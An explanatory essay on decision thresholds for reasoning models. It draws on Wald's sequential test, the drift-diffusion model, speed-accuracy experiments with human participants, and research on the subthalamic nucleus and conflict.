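# How much evidence a reasoning model should require before it answers

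## Evidence, thresholds and what a reasoning model does before it answers

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it gives a final answer. Current examples are OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The intermediate text is called a reasoning trace, and its length is usually measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a trace, the model may break a problem into steps, compare approaches and go back over earlier work. According to OpenAI's developer guide, a trace can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem.

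Writing a trace uses test-time compute, which is computation spent answering a query rather than training the model. Users pay for the trace and wait for it. OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output even though its API does not show them, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* gives a price of $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, so a 20,000-token trace costs 80 cents. Both companies provide an effort setting, but at any given setting the model determines how much to think about a particular question. A written request is less effective than the setting. In Anthropic's tests, a prompt line asking for less thinking did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above.

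A reasoning trace can end too early or too late. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) reports an experiment in which models received the evidence in medical cases turn by turn. When a model had submitted a wrong diagnosis too early, the researchers supplied the evidence up to the point where it was sufficient. The right diagnosis then received the highest probability in 49.2 to 78.4% of these cases, depending on the model. In those cases, the model could use the evidence but had answered before receiving it. Overthinking is the opposite fault, in which reasoning continues after it has stopped helping and either wastes tokens or loses a correct answer. *Settle* (2026), which presents a way to train models to stop, describes the wasteful kind, in which the model keeps checking and restating an answer that no longer changes.

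Common sense suggests that a model should require more evidence when the stakes are high, where stakes means how bad a wrong answer would be relative to the value of a right one and the effort of more thinking. The mathematics of stopping supports this fairly directly. Common sense also suggests more caution when there is conflict, meaning that candidate answers, sources or instructions support incompatible answers at the same time. The case for this is less simple, as a coin-tossing example will show.

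### Wald's sequential test

Sequential sampling means taking evidence piece by piece and deciding after each piece whether to stop. The decision threshold is the amount of evidence, or the level of confidence, at which the decision maker stops and decides. Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) gave the method its standard form, the sequential probability ratio test. George Barnard independently developed the same theory, also through wartime work.

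The test chooses between two hypotheses, H1 and H2, each of which assigns a definite probability to every possible observation. It runs as follows.

1. Start a running total at zero.
2. Take one observation. Divide its probability under H1 by its probability under H2, and take the logarithm of the result. This log-likelihood ratio is positive if the observation favours H1 and negative if it favours H2.
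3. Add it to the total.
4. If the total has reached the upper threshold, accept H1. If it has reached the lower threshold, accept H2. Otherwise return to step 2.

When the decision maker will tolerate the same error rate e in both directions, the thresholds lie at about plus and minus

ln((1 − e)/e).

If Z is the likelihood ratio at the upper threshold, every sequence of observations that ends there is at least Z times as probable under H1 as under H2. Summed over all these sequences, the chance of accepting H1 when it is true, 1 − e, is at least Z times the chance of accepting it when it is false, e. So Z can be no larger than (1 − e)/e, and Wald set the two equal. The result is approximate because the last observation usually takes the total a little past the threshold, which makes the test slightly more accurate than its target. If one hypothesis is more probable at the start, the total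 begins at the logarithm of the prior odds instead of at zero, and the favoured hypothesis needs less new evidence.

In 1948 Wald and Wolfowitz proved that the sequential test needs the fewest observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true, among all procedures whose error rates are at least as low. The comparison includes procedures that fix the number of observations beforehand. Because the result concerns averages, a single run can still be long.

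Suppose a coin lands on one side 60% of the time, and the question is whether that side is heads or tails. Each head multiplies the odds that it is heads by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The running total of the log odds is therefore the lead of heads over tails times ln 1.5, about 0.405. For a 5% error rate the threshold is ln 19, or 2.94, which a lead of seven just misses and a lead of eight passes, so the test stops when one side is eight ahead. The right side is ahead 96.2% of the time and the wrong side 3.8% of the time, which gives the right side an average final lead of 7.4. Each toss adds an average of 0.2 (0.6 − 0.4) to that lead, so the test takes 37 tosses on average (7.4/0.2).

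| Target error | Threshold, ln((1 − e)/e) | Lead needed | Error actually made | Average number of tosses | Tosses needed if the number is fixed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.94 | 8 | 3.8% | 37 | roughly 65 |
| 1% | 4.60 | 12 | 0.8% | 59 | roughly 130 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 18 | 0.07% | 90 | roughly 230 |

Making the error target fifty times stricter, from 5% to 0.1%, takes less than two and a half times as many tosses, because the threshold grows only with the logarithm of the odds. This is the basic case for a higher threshold at higher stakes, because when errors become much more harmful, a modest amount of extra sampling removes most of them. Difficulty increases the number of tosses much more. If the coin favours one side by only 55 to 45, and the decision maker knows this, a 5% error rate takes a lead of 15 and about 136 tosses.

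Under the test's assumptions, a record of 8 heads and no tails justifies exactly the same confidence as a record of 54 heads and 46 tails, because heads lead by 8 in both. Mixed evidence takes longer to reach the threshold, and that delay is all the extra caution needed, so there is no reason to raise the threshold as well. This holds only if the 60% figure is right. Anyone who saw 54 heads and 46 tails would begin to doubt that the coin was a 60–40 coin, and that doubt, unlike the disagreement among the tosses, is a good reason to want more evidence.

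The test rests on two assumptions, and its result doesn't show when either fails. The first is that one of two known hypotheses is true. If the coin is actually fair, the lead will still reach eight eventually, after 64 tosses on average, and the test will confidently report a bias that does not exist. The second assumption is that the observations are independent. If every toss after the first is just a copy of it, the lead reaches eight after eight "tosses" and sampling stops, but the error rate is 40% rather than the calculated rate of under 4%. Raising the threshold would not help, because a hundred copies provide no more evidence than one.

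### The drift-diffusion model

If the observations come faster and faster and each one carries less and less, the jagged running total turns into a continuous random path. The drift-diffusion model describes that path. Psychologists took it up to explain how people choose between two options and how long they take, and Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (2006), worked out its relation to Wald's test and to rival accounts. Let x be the evidence for the correct option minus the evidence for the other, starting at zero. Over a short time dt it changes by

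dx = A dt + c dW.

The drift rate A is the average speed at which evidence moves towards one option, and it is low when a question is hard. The second term is random noise of strength c. A decision comes when x reaches +z, the threshold for the correct option, or −z, the threshold for the wrong one. Two formulas then give the error rate and the mean decision time:

error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2Az/c²))

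mean decision time = (z/A) tanh(Az/c²)

With A, c and z all equal to 1, the error rate is 12% and the mean time is 0.76 units. Doubling z cuts the error rate to 1.8% but raises the mean time to 1.93. Halving the drift rate A instead, with z at 1, gives an error rate of 27% and a mean time of 0.92. Solving the error-rate formula for the threshold gives 2Az/c² = ln((1 − e)/e), which is Wald's threshold, so a given accuracy requires the same amount of evidence in both models.

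The height z corresponds to a fixed error rate only when the drift rate is fixed, as it was in the coin example, where the bias was known. A decision maker who uses one z for a mix of easy and hard questions, unable to tell them apart, will make few errors on the easy ones and many on the hard ones. Roger Ratcliff built this variation into the model in 1978 because, as *The Drift Diffusion Model* (Krajbich, 2026) recounts, the simple model predicted that right and wrong choices would take equally long, and in people they rarely did. When the drift rate varies from question to question, errors are slower on average because most of them occur on hard questions, which take longer. Reasoning models show a similar pattern, in that wrong traces tend to be longer than right ones. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) cites this finding as part of the case for giving up early.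 But a long trace is partly a symptom of a hard question, so the correlation alone does not prove that the length caused the error.

If difficulty varies, a long time without a decision suggests that the drift rate is low and that waiting longer will help little. This is one argument for a threshold that falls as time passes within a single decision. Krajbich lists it as an open debate whether thresholds in the brain fall with time, whether a growing urgency amplifies the evidence, or whether old evidence leaks away. He also mentions recordings from monkeys judging the direction of moving dots. The activity of certain neurons climbed faster when more of the dots moved together but reached the same level just before each choice, which fits a constant threshold.

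Raising the threshold z makes answers slower but more accurate, so the best value of z depends on how much harm errors and delays do.

### When to stop thinking and when to answer

Wald's test gives an answer as soon as it stops collecting evidence. A reasoning model can also abstain, which means it finishes thinking and then declines to answer. So there are two thresholds, which discussions of "how sure a model should be" often conflate. The stopping threshold determines whether the model keeps thinking, and the answering threshold determines whether its current answer is good enough to give. Early exit, which means ending a reasoning trace before the model would have ended it and taking its current answer, changes only the stopping threshold, while a rule that a medical chatbot should reply "I don't know" whenever its confidence is below 95% changes only the answering threshold.

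Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025), in *Is That Your Final Answer?*, varied thinking length and the confidence threshold separately. They gave 30 hard competition mathematics problems to two open models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, and forced each trace to a set length between 500 and 8,000 tokens. If a model tried to finish early, they suppressed the end marker and added the word "Wait"; at the limit they cut the trace off. They then accepted the answer only if the model's probability for it exceeded a cutoff of 0, 0.5 or 0.95. With the cutoff at 0, the models answered everything, and accuracy rose with length. With a high cutoff, longer thinking mainly increased coverage, the share of questions that a system answers instead of abstaining, and the accuracy of the answers given sometimes fell. Jurayj and colleagues attribute that fall to the larger number of questions answered, rather than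 to harm from longer thinking. Short traces had exceeded the cutoff on only a few problems, and longer ones added answers that were right less often. They also found that R1's average confidence in its correct answers rose with length. Thirty problems are a small sample, but in any such study, accuracy figures at different levels of coverage are not directly comparable.

Stakes affect the stopping and answering thresholds differently. The compute needed to generate more tokens matters only to the stopping threshold, because the model has finished reasoning by the time the answering threshold applies. The penalty for a wrong answer and the value of abstaining matter to both. Davidov and colleagues base their rule on the value of abstaining. They count a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and give abstention a fixed value between the two, for instance because a human expert or a stronger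 model will take over. At each token, a small added network estimates the chance that the trace will end in a correct answer, and the model stops and abstains once the estimate drops below the value of abstaining. If abstaining is worth 0.3, a trace continues only while its estimated chance of success is at least 30%. On a set of olympiad problems where the model Qwen2.5 was right 43% of the time, the rule raised accuracy to 91% on the remaining answers when it withheld nine in ten; the best competing method reached 75%. The rule determines both when to stop and whether to answer, but only for traces that are going badly. A promising trace still needs another rule for when to stop.

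Psychologists have long distinguished making a choice from being willing to stand by it. In one kind of rodent experiment, the animal picks a port according to a smell, then either waits there for an uncertain reward or leaves to start again. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) adapts this design to language models: the model selects an answer, sees that answer again together with any reasoning trace, and then commits to it or abstains. The models' reported confidence tracked their readiness to commit more closely than it tracked whether they were right. An answering threshold depends on calibration, which is how well stated confidence matches the frequency of being right. The assumptions of Wald's test guarantee calibration, but a language model's calibration has to be checked.

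### What the theory needs before it fits a language model

A coin toss is plainly a piece of evidence, but what counts as evidence in a reasoning model is much less clear. In the medical cases above, the evidence is new information from outside, so the analogy with sampling is close. *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (2026) instead treats each complete answer from a model as one observation and asks again until the total reaches a Wald-style threshold. Within a single trace, though, the model receives no new information and only works on the question it was given at the start.

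A letter-counting task shows what that work can involve. In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) showed seven models 20 to 60 letters, one per turn, and asked which of two target letters had occurred more often. In the easiest condition, the targets split about 60 to 40, much like the coin. When the models answered directly, they did about as well as guessing, and the last few letters influenced their answers far more than the rest. When they thought first, they did better, and every letter influenced the answer almost equally. In the traces the researchers inspected, the models went back through the letters, wrote down running counts and used them in the final answer. Thinking here seems to have produced the total that direct answers lacked. Xue and colleagues note that they have not ruled out the other possibility, that the count already existed and thinking made it usable.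 Their models were also small, with at most 12 billion parameters active per token.

The usual way to track how evidence builds up inside a trace is to interrupt the reasoning and ask the model to commit to a trial answer. *Settle* takes trial answers at successive points of a finished trace and calls an answer stable if every later one agrees with it. Stability is useful to measure, but it describes the model's preference and doesn't show that the answer is correct. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) finds models committing early to wrong answers. It also points out the practical difficulty that whether a preference will last is known only afterwards. A simple rule that stopped as soon as the preference looked strong and steady always found a stopping point, but on some tasks the preference at that point poorly predicted the model's final answer.

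Independence is the most obviously doubtful assumption. Each token in a trace depends on all the tokens before it, so a model that makes a mistake in its third line may repeat the consequences for pages, and every repetition will look like agreement, as if one coin toss had been copied and counted again. Separate answers from the same model are better, since each is generated without access to the others, but they share the same training and can share the same mistake. The restriction to two known hypotheses is also a problem, because most questions put to a language model have many possible answers, and the right one may not have come up yet. For choices among several options, Krajbich describes a rule that compares the leading option with the runner-up, but it is optimal only as accuracy approaches 100%, and there is little research on such choices.

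Time spent reasoning has to carry a penalty, or the best policy is never to stop. Tokens are a convenient unit for that penalty because they convert into money and, roughly, into waiting time. But token counts may not behave like decision time in the drift-diffusion model, where harder choices take longer. In the counting task, trace length grew strongly with the number of letters and much less with the closeness of the count. A token limit that suits one question may therefore be too tight for another that is longer but no harder.

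Finally, a rule has to cover the case in which the evidence never reaches the threshold. Under Wald's assumptions every run eventually ends, but a reasoning model has a hard limit, which is 128,000 output tokens per request for Fable 5.2, and users often set a lower one. Both OpenAI and Anthropic warn that reasoning can use up the whole allowance before any answer text appears, so that the user pays for the trace and receives no answer. OpenAI advises developers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens when they start out. A designer can do better than this unplanned abstention by deciding beforehand whether the model should give its current best answer at the limit, abstain openly, or lower its threshold as it reasons so that it decides sooner.

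## How high the threshold should be: human observers paid for speed and accuracy

The drift-diffusion formulas give an error rate and a mean decision time for every threshold z, but choosing z also takes a price for errors and a price for time. In 1965 the psychologist Ward Edwards worked out the best threshold for an observer who pays for every moment of watching and pays a fine for every wrong answer. Bogacz and colleagues derive his result again in their own notation. The observer should minimise

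(cost per unit of time × mean decision time) + (cost of an error × error rate).

Only the ratio of the two prices affects the answer. This ratio, R, is the cost of an error divided by the cost of one unit of time. R is an amount of time, so R = 100 means an error is as bad as a wait of 100 units. For a language model, the unit could be a token. At Fable 5.2's price, a mistake that costs the user $4 has an R of 100,000 tokens.

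### The threshold that costs least

Two abbreviations shorten the algebra. Let a = (A/c)², which measures the quality of the evidence, and let s = 2Az/c², which is the log odds of being right when the evidence reaches the threshold. With these, the error rate is 1/(1 + e^s) and the mean decision time is (s/2a) tanh(s/2). The total cost, in units of time, is then

(s/2a) tanh(s/2) + R/(1 + e^s).

Raising s a little adds waiting time at the rate (sinh s + s)/(4a cosh²(s/2)) and removes error cost at the rate R/(4 cosh²(s/2)). At the best threshold the two rates are equal, and cancelling what they share leaves

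sinh s + s = aR.

Here sinh s is (e^s − e^−s)/2, which is close to half of e^s when s is above about 2. The left side increases steadily from zero, so exactly one value of s satisfies the condition. There is no simple formula for this value, but it is easy to compute numerically. The results for a = 1 are as follows.

| Cost of an error in units of time, R | Log odds at the threshold, s | Error rate | Mean decision time | Expected loss from errors |
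|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.69 | 6.4% | 1.17 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 5.24 | 0.52% | 2.59 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 7.59 | 0.05% | 3.79 | 0.50 |

When the penalty for an error rises a hundredfold, the best decision time only a little more than triples. For large R, the condition is roughly s = ln(2aR), so each tenfold rise in R adds about 2.3 to the log odds and a little over one unit of time. The last column shows that the error rate is almost inversely proportional to the penalty. At high stakes, an observer who adjusts the threshold properly therefore expects to lose about half a unit to errors whatever the penalty, and almost all of the extra loss from raising the stakes comes from longer decision times.

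Mistakes about the stakes are much less symmetrical. If an observer uses the threshold for R = 10 when the true R is 1,000, the total cost is about 65 units, fifteen times the 4.3 units for the best threshold. If the observer instead uses the threshold for R = 1,000 when the true R is 10, the total cost is 3.8 units, about twice the best threshold's 1.8. A decision maker who is unsure of the stakes should therefore lean towards the higher threshold.

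### Harder questions justify less confidence

The condition depends on the stakes only through the product aR, so the quality of the evidence matters as much as the stakes. Halving the drift rate divides a by four, so the stakes would have to be four times as high to justify the same confidence. If the stakes don't change, the observer should answer at a lower level of confidence. The next table varies only the drift rate, keeping R at 100 and the noise c at 1.

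| Drift rate, A | Confidence at which to stop | Threshold in raw evidence, z | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | 1.67 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 99.5% | 2.62 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 97.7% | 3.75 | 7.2 |
| 0.25 | 89.3% | 4.25 | 13.4 |
| 0.1 | 62.0% | 2.45 | 5.9 |
| 0.01 | 50.1% | 0.25 | 0.1 |

As the evidence weakens down the table, confidence keeps falling, but the threshold in raw evidence rises to a peak of about 4.3 and then drops towards zero. When evidence is strong, a small lead is convincing. As it weakens, noise can produce the same lead by chance, so the observer needs a larger one. Eventually the evidence is so weak that waiting for a convincing lead would take more time than the added accuracy justifies, and the best policy is to guess at once. Decision times also peak, and Bogacz and colleagues put the longest at about 0.136 times R, on questions where an observer following the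 best policy is still wrong about 13.5% of the time.

The common-sense rule that higher stakes call for more thought therefore holds only if more thought brings in evidence at a useful rate. The calculation also assumes that the observer has to answer. With a drift rate of 0.1, even the best policy has an expected loss of 44 units, 38 of them from errors. If a model could pass such a question to a person for a loss of 20 units, it would do better to pass it on immediately than to follow this policy.

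### Rewards per minute

Bogacz and colleagues describe two early experiments that tested whether people choose thresholds of about the right height when money is at stake. Busemeyer and Rapoport (1988) found that participants chose thresholds close to the ones that minimised their costs. Myung and Busemeyer (1989) showed participants medical test results one by one until they chose a diagnosis. Their thresholds moved close to the best value after hundreds of trials. The participants seemed to learn partly by trial and error, repeating a change in the threshold after a reward and reversing it after a mistake.

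Later experiments mostly dropped the fee for watching and limited the total time instead. The participant then tries to maximise the reward rate, which is the number of correct answers per unit of time. Slow decisions cost nothing directly, but they leave fewer chances to earn. If T is the time that passes between a wrong answer and the next question, including any penalty delay and the time taken to perceive and respond, the best threshold satisfies

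e^s − 1 + s = 2aT.

The gap T takes the place of R. With a = 1, lengthening the gap from 5 units to 50 lowers the optimal error rate from about 10% to about 1%. When questions come quickly, a mistake wastes little time, so it is better to answer fast. Anyone with a fixed computing budget and a long queue of questions is in a similar position, because tokens used on one question are not available for the next.

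Most studies of reward rate found people too cautious. Bogacz and colleagues proved that a threshold slightly above the best one loses less reward than a threshold the same amount below it, and they suggest this as a reason for the caution. People who are unsure where the best threshold lies should therefore aim high. Evans, Bennett and Brown (2018), in *Optimal or not; depends on the task*, suspected that the experiments were partly responsible. Earlier designs had such short gaps between questions that the best policy required people to answer more hastily than they could or were willing to.

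They gave 80 students a slower task, judging which way a cloud of dots was moving, with a gap of 0.8 seconds after a correct answer and 2.6 seconds after a wrong one. The students began too cautiously, but after about ten blocks of 60 trials their average threshold was close to the best one. Individual thresholds still varied widely, with about as many people too hasty as too cautious. Evans and colleagues fitted a model that set everyone's threshold at the best value, and it did worse than the three alternatives that allowed other values. These results suggest that people are not cautious by nature, but that few of them individually settle on the best threshold.

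### When easy and hard questions are mixed

So far the observer has known how good the evidence is. In the coin example, only the lead mattered, not the number of tosses. If the observer does not know how good the evidence is, the time taken matters too.

Malhotra, Leslie and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Indecision by Changing the Decision Boundary*, studied this situation with arrows that pointed up or down. In an easy game, 70% of the arrows pointed towards a reward. A lead of three arrows in one direction gives 93% confidence, however many arrows have appeared. In a mixed game, half the trials used these arrows and half used useless ones that were right only 50% of the time. Players could not tell which kind of trial they were in. In this game, a lead of three gives 75% confidence after three arrows, 66% after thirteen and 59% after twenty-three.

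In a game that mixes easy and hard trials, the best threshold starts between the best threshold for easy trials alone and the best for hard trials alone. As time passes without a decision, the trial is increasingly likely to be a hard one, so the threshold moves towards the one that suits hard trials. It can move either way, because the best threshold for a single difficulty first rises and then falls as trials get harder. If the hard trials are nearly hopeless, their best threshold is close to zero, so the threshold for the mixture should fall steeply. If they are only moderately hard, it may stay flat or even rise slightly. Mixed difficulty therefore justifies a decreasing threshold, in units of raw evidence, only when some of the trials are close to impossible.

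A threshold can also fall for a different reason when the options differ in value and neither is right or wrong. Tajima, Drugowitsch and Pouget (2016), in *Optimal policy for value-based decision-making*, analysed a diner who chooses between two lunch menus of uncertain quality and loses some reward for every second of thought. Evidence improves the diner's estimates less and less as it accumulates, so the lead one menu needs before the diner should choose it shrinks with time. If the menus still look equally good after a long comparison, choosing the worse one probably loses little.

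### Six experiments with visible evidence

In most laboratory tasks, researchers can't observe the evidence a participant has gathered, so they have to infer the threshold from response times and errors. Malhotra and colleagues avoided this by showing the evidence one piece at a time and recording each piece. They ran six experiments with 24 participants each. Each game lasted a fixed time, such as four or five minutes, and players could make as many decisions as they liked in that time. Every correct decision earned about two cents, and the highest earner in each experiment won a prize of about $25.

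In the first experiment, a Pacman figure stopped at a fork in a path and a new arrow appeared every 200 milliseconds until the player chose a direction. A picture of an elephant or a penguin showed whether the arrows were 70% reliable or uninformative. In mixed games, a wall hid the animal. Players knew the reliabilities beforehand and practised every type of game. A correct choice led to the next fork after 3 seconds and a wrong one after 10.

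To find each player's threshold, the researchers first removed the arrows that appeared after the player had decided but before the key press, usually just the last one. For every remaining arrow, they noted the lead so far, the time elapsed and whether the player waited or chose. They then used logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from other quantities, to estimate the odds of choosing at each combination of lead and time. They defined the threshold as the line where the player was equally likely to wait or choose, and its slope showed whether the threshold fell over time. For mixed games, they used only the trials with 70% arrows, so that any difference from the easy games came from what the player did not know rather than from the arrows.

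The other five experiments used striped patches that flashed to the left or right of a central cross instead of the arrows. The last column of the table gives the average difference in slope, in degrees, between mixed games and single-difficulty games. A positive number means the threshold fell more steeply in mixed games.

| Experiment | Time between cues | Reliability of cues, easy and hard | Gap after a correct and a wrong answer | Best threshold in mixed games | Extra fall in mixed games |
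|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 ms | 70%, 50% | 3 s, 10 s | falls | 15.9° |
| 2a | 200 ms | 72%, 50% | 3.3 s, 10 s | falls | 15.8° |
| 2b | 50 ms | 72%, 50% | 0.8 s, 2.5 s | falls | 11.8° |
| 2c | 200 ms | 72%, 50% | 10 s, 10 s | falls | 18.0° |
| 2d | 50 ms | 72%, 50% | 2.5 s, 2.5 s | falls | 7.2° (not significant) |
| 3 | 50 ms | 90%, 60% | 3.5 s, 3.5 s | rises slightly | −9.9° |

In five of the six experiments, the difference was statistically significant and in the direction the theory predicts. Experiment 3 is the most informative, because a general habit of growing impatient in mixed games would have made thresholds fall there too. Thresholds fell in games with only the 60% cues but stayed roughly constant in mixed games, where the best policy would have raised them.

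Players' thresholds also fell in single-difficulty games, where the best threshold is constant. In Experiment 1, thresholds in easy games sloped down by an average of 11 degrees. To explain this, Malhotra and colleagues computed what every combination of threshold height and slope would have earned. Earnings dropped quickly if the threshold rose with time but only gradually if it fell, so a player who was unsure of the right slope risked less by letting the threshold fall. Most players' thresholds lay in the region where earnings were high but below the maximum.

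The same reasoning could explain why the effect was weak in Experiment 2d. Making the two gaps equal leaves the best policy unchanged but reduces how much a player loses by departing from it, so a player has less reason to get the slope right. However, Experiment 2c also had equal gaps, and it produced the largest average difference. Its players varied a great deal, and the analysis left out six of the 24 because they did no better than chance in mixed games. The evidence that players responded to how much a wrong slope would reduce their earnings is therefore weaker than the evidence that they responded to the mixture of difficulties.

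Perhaps the oddest behaviour came in the games where every cue was worthless. The players knew this, and the best policy was to guess immediately, but in Experiment 1 they watched for about a second, or five arrows. In Experiment 2b they watched more than eight worthless cues on average, compared with fewer than seven in the easy games, where the cues helped. They lost little by this, because the gaps between trials took up much more time than the watching.

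### A hidden rise in the cost of time

Malhotra's players knew the rules of each game, but in *Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making*, Kira, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025) changed the cost of time without telling their participants. Four people judged whether a field of dots was drifting left or right, gaining a point for a correct answer and losing one for a mistake. They were told to earn points as fast as they could. The proportion of dots moving together varied from trial to trial between zero and about half. One trial in six had no coherent motion, so the mixture included the hopeless trials that make a decreasing threshold worthwhile.

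After a baseline period, the researchers set a hidden time limit on a random half of the trials. If the participant had not answered by then, the trial ended as though the participant had blinked or looked away. The limits would have cancelled about 10% of trials if nobody had changed their behaviour, but everybody sped up, and fewer than 5% were cancelled. On trials without a limit, response times fell by 34% when there was no coherent motion, but by only 9% when the motion was strongest. Accuracy fell slightly. Three of the four participants were markedly faster within the first session, after 9 to 12 cancellations.

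The researchers could not observe participants' internal evidence directly, so they inferred the threshold from response times, without assuming its shape. The thresholds already fell over time at baseline. With the hidden limits, they were lower and fell faster, which is in the same direction as the best adjustment. Participants earned about 99% of the points they would have earned with the best threshold.

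That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because participants could earn nearly the maximum with many different thresholds. The four participants' thresholds had quite different shapes, which each person seems to have kept and rescaled when time became scarcer. A simulation by Kira and colleagues gives better evidence that people adapted, since three of the four participants would have earned less if they had kept their baseline thresholds after the limits began. When the limits ended, three of the four slowed down again, though the thresholds did not quite return to their original height.

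### How much a decreasing threshold gains

A decreasing threshold is more complicated than a constant one, so it matters how much it increases the reward. *A theoretical analysis of the reward rate optimality of collapsing decision criteria* (Boehm, van Maanen and colleagues, 2019) compared the best changing threshold with the best constant one in simulations of a task in which two lights flash at different rates and the observer picks the faster one. A correct answer earned 1,000 points and a wrong one lost 500. The observer could make at most 30 observations, and points were deducted for each. In one version the deduction rose from about 4 points for the first observation to 37 for the last, which favours a falling threshold. In the other version the deductions ran in the opposite order, and the best threshold mostly rose until it collapsed at the end.

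Boehm and colleagues tried 201 combinations of flash rates, from very easy to impossible. The best constant threshold earned at least 95% of the maximum in 85% of the range when prices rose, and in 95% of the range when prices fell. The larger losses came mainly in difficult tasks with rising prices. In the most difficult tasks, the constant threshold lost nothing, because the best policy was to guess and a constant threshold can do that too. The results were much the same when the observer had only a rough estimate of the flash rates.

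In these simulations the penalty for each observation changed during a trial, but difficulty stayed the same across trials, so the results do not directly settle whether the threshold should decrease in mixed games. For mixed games, Boehm and colleagues cite Malhotra's calculations, in which a wide range of slopes, including a flat one, earned close to the maximum. The formulas suggest that a flat threshold would do worse when some questions have no useful evidence, because a constant threshold z keeps the observer waiting z²/c² units on average on each one. The threshold that suits R = 100 in the first table wastes 6.9 units on such a question, and the one that suits R = 1,000 wastes 14.4. The waste grows as the stakes rise and as such questions become more common.

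The comparison also assumes the best constant threshold, and finding it requires knowing both the stakes and the difficulty. In these simulations, a constant threshold at a good height usually lost less than 5% of the reward, but in the earlier example, setting the height for stakes a hundred times too low made the total cost fifteen times as large. A designer with limited time would therefore do better to work on the threshold's height before its slope.

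## Conflict between options and the brain's control of the threshold

In the calculations so far, the best threshold depended on the stakes, the quality of the evidence and the penalty for delay. Conflict did not affect it separately, because under Wald's assumptions, disagreement among the observations delays a decision without changing the threshold. Some neuroscientists nevertheless think that the human brain raises its threshold when options compete, and they have proposed a brain structure that could do this.

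### The subthalamic nucleus hypothesis

The subthalamic nucleus is a small part of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help control actions. It receives signals directly from the frontal cortex, and its activity broadly inhibits movement. Michael Frank, a cognitive scientist at Brown University, proposed that the nucleus delays a response when two options have similar support. On his account, this conflict increases activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, near the midline at the front of the brain. Signals from there excite the subthalamic nucleus, which holds back the impulsive response that another part of the basal ganglia is promoting. More evidence then accumulates before the person acts, which amounts to a higher threshold.

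A delay alone would not show that the threshold had risen, because a person who paused would also respond more slowly, without becoming more accurate. The drift-diffusion model counts such a pause as non-decision time, along with the time needed to see the stimulus and make the movement. Since a higher threshold makes responses more accurate as well as slower, researchers fit the model to response times and errors together to distinguish it from a pause.

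The nucleus is too small and too deep to record from easily without surgery, so most of the human evidence comes from people with Parkinson's disease who receive deep brain stimulation. Implanted electrodes deliver rapid electrical pulses, most commonly to this nucleus. The pulses relieve movement symptoms but also disrupt the nucleus's normal signalling. Researchers can compare the same patient's decisions with the stimulator on and off.

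James Cavanagh, Frank and colleagues did this in an experiment that Brown University (2011) describes. They asked 65 healthy people and 14 patients to choose between pairs of simple images. Participants learned through experience how rewarding each image was, and conflict was high when the two images were almost equally rewarding. On high-conflict choices, scalp electrodes detected more theta activity, a slow rhythm of about four to eight cycles per second, over the medial prefrontal cortex. In healthy participants and in patients whose stimulators were off, a larger increase went with a slower choice, and in the fitted model a higher threshold accounted for the slowing. When the stimulators were on, theta activity increased just as much, but its relationship with the threshold reversed, and patients chose faster and less accurately.

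In a second experiment, eight patients played the same game during their implant surgery. Electrodes in the nucleus recorded more activity on high-conflict choices, at frequencies and times similar to those of the frontal signal. *Prefrontal subthalamic theta signaling mediates delayed responses*, by Alijanpourotaghsara, Aron and colleagues, later reported recordings from 20 surgical patients. During conflict, theta activity rose first in the frontal cortex, then in the nucleus and then in the motor cortex.

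The reversal under stimulation is the most persuasive of these results, because the researchers changed the nucleus's activity instead of only observing it. The effect on accuracy is less consistent. *Action Initiation in the Human Dorsal Anterior Cingulate Cortex* summarises an earlier experiment by Frank's group, in which stimulation sped up high-conflict choices but did not change the overall error rate.

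It is also unclear whether slowing down was the best policy in the image game, since the experiments only show how the brain may raise a threshold under conflict. When two images bring nearly the same reward, choosing the worse one loses little reward, which was a reason to decide sooner in the lunch-menu example.

### A cautious task and a conflicting trial

If conflict raises the threshold, it could do so only during the conflicting decision or throughout a task in which conflict is common. Herz, Zavala and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Correlates of Decision Thresholds in the Human Subthalamic Nucleus*, ran an experiment that distinguishes these possibilities. Eleven patients with recently implanted electrodes judged whether most of the dots on a screen were moving left or right. The share of dots moving together rose steadily to half, so the evidence started weak and grew stronger.

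In the first task, the share grew at a low, medium or high rate. In the second task, half the trials were identical to the medium-rate trials of the first. In the other half, equal numbers of dots began moving left and right, and for 0.83 seconds there was no net evidence for either answer. After that, only the motion in the correct direction kept growing.

Patients took 15.7% longer on the medium-rate trials in the second task than on the identical trials in the first, and were about as accurate. The fitted thresholds were also higher across the second task. Conflicting trials therefore seem to have made patients more cautious even on trials without conflict.

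The conflicting trials fit the hypothesis less well. When Herz and colleagues let the threshold differ between the two kinds of trial in the second task, it was lower on conflicting trials than on ordinary ones, though still higher than in the first task. Patients responded at about the same speed on both kinds of trial but were 5.6% less accurate on the conflicting ones, apparently because they answered before collecting enough evidence.

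A threshold that falls steeply with time could produce this result, since patients would answer after a similar wait whatever they had seen, and would have less evidence by then on conflicting trials. The model that Herz and colleagues used cannot represent such a fall. *Basal ganglia components have distinct computational roles in decision-making dynamics* points out that the standard drift-diffusion model assumes a constant threshold within each decision, although theory often favours a decreasing one. The exact difference between the two kinds of trial is therefore uncertain. Even so, extra caution on conflicting trials would not produce more errors at the same speed.

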